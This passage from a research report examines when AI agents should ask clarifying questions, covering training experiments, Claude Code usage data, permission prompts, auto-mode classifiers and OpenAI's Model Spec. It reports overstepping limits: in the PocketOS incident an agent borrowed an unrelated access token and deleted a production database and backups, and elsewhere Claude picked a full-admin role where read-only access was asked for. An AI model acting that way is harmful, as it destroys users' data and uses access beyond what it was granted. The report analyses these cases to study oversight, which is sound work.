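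Deng and colleagues tested the clarifier with five agents. It raised their average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3% and asked 1.2 questions per task. With a larger clarifier that lacked this training, the agents succeeded 23.0% of the time, and the clarifier asked 2.6 questions per task. One agent, Qwen3-8B, succeeded in 15.4% of tasks with vague requests and only 18% with complete ones, so most of its failures had causes other than vagueness.

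Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with this reward for comparison and found smaller benefits. On a later version of the benchmark, the model's success rate rose from 23.8% to 25.0% on airline tasks and fell from 20.9% to 18.0% on shop tasks. Both changes are small compared with the variation between runs.

### Which missing facts matter in software

None of these rewards identifies in advance which kinds of missing information do the most harm. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied that question in *Asking What Matters* by removing information from reports of software problems. An agent solved 43.8% of the problems with the full reports, but 23.7% of 700 incomplete versions.

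The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict success from the kinds of information that remained. They ranked these kinds by Shapley value, which measures how much each one changes the prediction, averaged over combinations of the others. Descriptions of the error, such as an error message, had the highest value (0.183), followed by details of how to implement the fix (0.098). An error message may help because it often points to the faulty code. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the ranking is tentative.

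Vijayvargiya and colleagues also argue that the information people omit most often is not the information that matters most, but their figures conflict. In a table based on 112 real reports, error information is missing from 65% and the expected behaviour from 33%. The text reverses these two numbers, and the argument depends on the text being right.

They used the Shapley values to train an 8-billion-parameter model called CLARITI, which writes all its questions before the agent starts work. Its reward is the average of four scores. The first three are the shares of its questions that the user's report doesn't already answer, that aren't generic or repetitive, and that a user could answer. A user can usually share an error message, for example, but may not know the order in which the program's internal components run. The fourth score is higher when the questions ask about information with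 a high Shapley value.

| Questions from | Problems solved | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but with the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI and GPT-5 differ by only three of the 250 problems, so CLARITI's main gain is asking 41% fewer questions. Of its questions, 26.4% were about errors, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5. When the researchers left out the score for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. Even with that score, only about 37% of CLARITI's questions were answerable, about the same as for GPT-5.

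### What the experimenters decide

The improvements depend on what the researchers count as a good decision. CIGAsk needs every training request to be labeled as ambiguous or unambiguous. A demonstration would be harder to label, because whether its ambiguity matters depends on what the robot faces next. CLEAT avoids such labels by comparing results, but it needs to restart the same conversation several times, which is rarely possible with a real person.

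The rules of a test can also exclude reasonable behaviour. In parts of AskBench, a benchmark from *When and What to Ask* (2026), the model's first message may contain only questions. A model would break this rule if it gave the figures for both 2018 and 2019 and then asked which one the user wanted, although many users might prefer that reply.

Training experiments also differ in how they penalize questions. CIGAsk deducts 0.3 points for a needless question, just under a third of the reward for a correct answer, and a second one adds no further penalty. CLEAT doesn't penalize questions unless the benchmark does, although they use up turns. CLARITI's reward has no explicit penalty for asking, but most of its parts are proportions or averages, so a weak extra question usually lowers it. A model trained under any of these schemes could ask too often for a busy user, or too rarely where mistakes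 are dangerous.

The choice of simulated user affects training as well as testing. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a 3-billion-parameter model as the simulated user, CIGAsk's answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.677, and it asked about only 46.2% of ambiguous requests. In a check of eight cases, the smaller model's reply matched its intended meaning only once, and a model that gets misleading replies learns that good questions don't help.

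*Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data* (2026) warns that success rates can rise just because the part of the system that solves the task has improved, even if the questions have not. Vijayvargiya and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the software-repair agent unchanged throughout.

### Unfamiliar tasks and real users

Some evidence suggests that these skills carry over to new tasks. Deng and colleagues trained their clarifier only on shop tasks, but the agents' average success on airline tasks rose from 24.5% to 29.9%, or about three more of the 50 tasks. CLEAT also improved on two kinds of conversation absent from its training. In one, a game of twenty questions, its success rate rose from 49.1% to 57.7%.

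The evidence for CIGAsk is less clear. After training on company accounts, it asked for clarification on 9.4% of the general-knowledge questions in the NQ Open dataset. Li and colleagues present this as restraint, but Zhang and colleagues report that annotators found about 56% of the dataset's questions ambiguous, so the model may have missed many chances to ask.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* hides details from descriptions of photographs and trains Qwen3-8B by rewarding it for recovering them through questions. With the same number of questions to a simulated user, the trained model recovered 78.2% of the hidden details, compared with 27.7% for the original model. When neither could ask questions, the trained model recovered 13.6% and the original 14.8%, so the gain came from better questions rather than better guesses. The paper also includes a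 test with real users.

In a preregistered study, 76 people tried to recreate photographs with an image generator over 456 sessions. They wrote a request, then answered up to 15 questions, stopping when they wanted. With the trained model, their images matched the photographs better, and they answered fewer questions and spent less time. But the model had to keep asking until the person stopped, so the study tested its choice of questions and not its ability to decide when to ask.

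In simulations where the trained models could decide when to stop, they asked too few questions, and the share of details they recovered fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. Training with simulated users who lost patience gave no clear advantage, even when the test users were impatient too. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) reports a similar problem in conversations where a model has to work out which object a user means. When two questions were necessary, a model trained with an existing reinforcement learning method called ArCHer stopped at the right point 64.7% of the time, compared with 89.1% for a model trained on example conversations. When three were necessary, the rates were 34.2% and 66.7%. A model trained with BACE, a new reinforcement learning method, reached 85.3% with two questions and 83.3% with three, so models can learn to ask several questions before answering, at least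 with simulated users.

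## Records from deployed agents and the rules their developers set

Unlike the simulated users in most training experiments, real users of an agent may have deadlines, half-formed plans and files they can't risk losing. Anthropic has published data on how often Claude Code, a deployed agent that edits software and runs commands on a user's computer, stops to ask its users a question. The data show how people respond when an agent keeps asking, but not whether an agent would notice that a demonstration is ambiguous, because Claude Code's users mostly give written instructions.

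### How often Claude Code asks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 interactive sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions, so they had Claude judge how complex each user's goal was and why the work stopped. In a parallel analysis of other agents built on Claude, tasks ranged in complexity from editing a line of code to writing a compiler.

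Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and its questions increased faster than their interruptions as tasks got harder.

The researchers suggest that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. Claude may also ask more questions on complex tasks because they involve more decisions. If a hard task has ten times as many decisions as an easy one and Claude asks twice as many questions, it asks only a fifth as many per decision.

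Many of the stops had little to do with what the user wanted. The last column below is an interpretation of the reasons Anthropic lists.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | What it needed |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | The user's intent or technical preference |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Facts |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user's intent |
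| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | Access |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Permission |

Only 13% of Claude's stops were clearly about intent, or 48% if stops to offer a choice between approaches also count. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). In 17% of interruptions, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements.

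### Questions the logs can't count

These figures don't show whether the questions were necessary or how often Claude should have asked and didn't. Suppose 20 out of 100 sessions contain an ambiguity that matters. One agent asks in 10 of those 20 sessions and in no others. A second agent asks in 10 of the 80 clear sessions and guesses in all the ambiguous ones. Both agents ask in 10% of sessions, but the first is far more useful.

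A person who interrupts Claude to correct it may be supplying something it should have asked about, so interruptions reveal some of the questions it missed. But if a user overlooks a wrong guess, or finds it a week later, the session contains no correction. Some corrections concern facts that Claude had no reason to think were missing. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode could affect the results.

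Researchers could learn more by asking a sample of users who have tried the finished work which of the agent's questions were unnecessary and which of its assumptions were wrong. Benchmark designers get this information by deleting a known fact from the instructions.

The same study shows that people supervise Claude differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving individual actions about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this rises to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something looks wrong. This works well for mistakes that build up slowly, but not for actions that can't be undone, such as sending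 an email.

Irreversible actions appear to be rare. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Claude, the researchers classed 0.8%, or about 8,000, as irreversible. A well-chosen question is likely to be most useful before one of these actions.

### Permission prompts

By default, Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Flowhat's *Why Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026.

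A perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe and useful, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To measure attention, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. Early in a session, testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more prompts they caught about 5%.

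The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user and may have been less careful. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline within sessions, since the testers had equally little at stake at the beginning.

Because of this decline, a prompt can take more time than it saves. Suppose one command in 1,000 would cause ten hours of damage. A user who always caught it would save an average of 36 seconds per prompt. One who catches 17% of dangerous commands saves about 6 seconds per prompt, and one who catches 5% saves less than 2. If each prompt takes five seconds to answer, prompting saves slightly more time than it takes at the start of the session, but less after 50 prompts. Here, each extra question also makes later answers less reliable, an effect the earlier calculations left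 out.

A permission prompt also differs from a question about intent, because the user is only approving or rejecting one step. The robot's question about moving the blue mug was similar, and it was worth only a third as much as its question about the red book.

Users of Claude Code reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. At those rates, a yes-or-no answer to a permission prompt provides at most 0.19 bits of information on average, compared with at most 0.96 bits for a plan. Rejecting a single command could still prevent serious damage, but a plan shows how the agent has understood the whole task, so the user can correct a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it.

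Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used "auto mode" by default. A separate classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Claude then looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approval.

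The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the testers' study. This comparison leaves out how many safe commands it would have blocked, and a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

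### The PocketOS deletion

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a first-hand account by PocketOS's founder (Crane), describes how an agent deleted the company's production database without asking in April 2026. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking, and the database held the live data they relied on. The agent was running Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor. The same command also deleted the backups stored with the database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

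A summary on Bubbles gives the most detailed sequence of events:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test environment separate from the live service.
2. Its credentials didn't match, so it couldn't continue.
3. It set out to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
4. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Someone had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes.
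5. It sent the command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation.

The deletion is the best-supported part of this account, because Crane reported it first-hand and had to deal with the consequences. The agent's reasons are much less certain. According to Crane's post, the agent wrote a confession when asked to explain itself, listing the safety rules it had broken. But a language model can write a convincing explanation whether or not it describes what led to the action. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* (2026) advises caution about the details for this reason.

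Accounts of the damage also differ. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. The Verge reports that PocketOS eventually got the data back. Both can be true if the loss was temporary.

The agent had at least three chances to ask. When the credentials failed, it could have reported the problem and asked how to proceed. Asking then would probably have prevented the deletion, but an agent that stopped at every failed login would interrupt people constantly.

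Asking "May I delete the staging volume to fix the credentials?" just before the deletion might not have prevented it. If the agent wrongly believed that the volume belonged only to staging, it would have passed that belief on to the user, who might have approved the deletion out of habit. A better question would have named the volume, listed its contents and said that the deletion was permanent. The agent could have looked up much of this itself. Nobody at PocketOS wanted to lose the live database, so the agent was missing a fact about the volume rather than about the user's intent.

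The best time to ask was probably when the agent found the token. It could have asked, "I found a token for managing web domains in an unrelated file. May I use it to delete a storage volume?" The user could have seen that something was wrong without knowing what the volume contained. Few staging tasks require an agent to borrow credentials from elsewhere, so the question would have been rare, and people would have been less likely to approve it automatically.

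The earlier rule for comparing a mistake with a question supports asking even if the agent was nearly certain. Suppose an answer would have taken five minutes and a wrong deletion would cause a 30-hour (1,800-minute) outage. Acting without asking would be better only if the probability of a mistake were below 5/1,800, so the agent would have to be more than 99.7% sure that the deletion was right. Counting the disruption to PocketOS's customers would raise the threshold further.

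A confirmation step at Railway would have helped only if a person had to answer it. If the prompt had gone to the agent, the agent could have answered yes. Limiting the token to web domains would have blocked the command without a confirmation step, and backups stored elsewhere would have made the mistake easier to repair.

A single incident doesn't establish how often agents make this kind of mistake. Nobody has counted how many agents met a similar credential problem and stopped, or how many deleted something less important and went unnoticed. Anthropic's figures of 6.3% and 2.4% don't establish the rate either, because they cover only sessions its safety systems had already flagged. In the UnderspecBench tests, agents often changed the wrong object, but the researchers had designed those tasks to be risky and ambiguous.

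### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) date its principles for agents to September 2025, after the company released an agent that could act on websites. The 27 October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) covers the same decisions as this report's calculations, but in words instead of numbers.

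| Guidance in the October 2025 version | Corresponding part of the calculation |
|---|---|
| Assume that users want roughly what "an average, reasonable human being" would want | Prior |
| Avoid trivial questions | Cost of asking |
| If goals are unclear during a task with real effects, minimise "expected irreversible costs" | Probability of a mistake multiplied by its harm |
| If uncertainty remains, choose something acceptable in all plausible scenarios | Worst-case loss |

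For an ordinary unclear request, OpenAI tells the model to give a robust answer or a safe guess, "stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions as appropriate". A stated assumption can work as a question that takes little effort to answer. In one example, a user asks the assistant to book a business trip to London, and the assistant replies with a short plan that assumes a preference for non-stop flights and a $4,000 limit. It asks for corrections before it books anything. The user can check several guesses at once and needs to respond only to the wrong ones, though this works less well if the user doesn't read the plan.

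OpenAI's guidance on irreversible actions often reduces the need for the assistant to be certain what the user wants. When a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, the preferred response is to suggest archiving them instead, so that a wrong guess can be undone. The assistant also offers to show which newsletters it has selected before it unsubscribes from them.

For longer tasks, OpenAI requires the user and the assistant to share an understanding of what the assistant may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause. OpenAI warns against making this scope so narrow that frequent confirmations "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". The testers who caught 5% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts had much the same habit.

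Some of these rules don't depend on a fresh comparison of costs and benefits. The assistant must get approval before it goes beyond the agreed scope, even if doing so seems to be in the user's interest. Every scope must also have a time limit. A perfectly calibrated agent would sometimes do worse under such rules, because it would stop when it could safely have continued. But an agent can be confident and wrong, and a fixed limit doesn't rely on its estimate of its own reliability. Applied to PocketOS, the rule would have required the agent to ask before using the token, however sure it was about the volume. (The agent ran on an Anthropic model, so OpenAI's rules didn't apply to it.)

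OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models taking more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions in situations their instructions don't address. The new version has a subsection on how earlier conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's view of what someone wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI also revised the guidance on side effects, according to its release note in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

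A robot that uses more context should ask fewer questions. If it remembers that a person shelved mugs last week, it has a better prior for what they want today. But if the person was only tidying up for a guest, that memory could make the robot more confident in a wrong guess.

### Judgement and outside checks

Anthropic also relies partly on the model's judgement, training Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and it recommends that other developers do the same. Auto mode adds a classifier that doesn't depend on Claude noticing its own uncertainty. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier caught the mismatch. Claude may have had no doubt about what the person wanted, in which case training it to ask when unsure wouldn't have helped.

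Auto mode also has some fixed limits. For example, the classifier is designed never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. For most other actions, the classifier judges whether the action is dangerous and whether it fits the request. It can miss a wrong guess that looks harmless, such as editing the wrong one of two similar reports. To prevent that mistake, the model still has to ask which report the user means, or the user has to notice the wrong choice.

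OpenAI's phrase "as appropriate" leaves the same judgement to its models. Neither company's guidance gives a probability at which a model should stop and ask, and a single number would be wrong for most tasks. Worked examples could show models when to ask, but Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Model Spec is that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. It is easy to decide to ask before deleting a customer database, but harder to decide whether to ask when a user wants "the old draft" removed from a folder with two drafts, where one is a year older, the other has "old" in its name, and the user has already answered four questions that morning.
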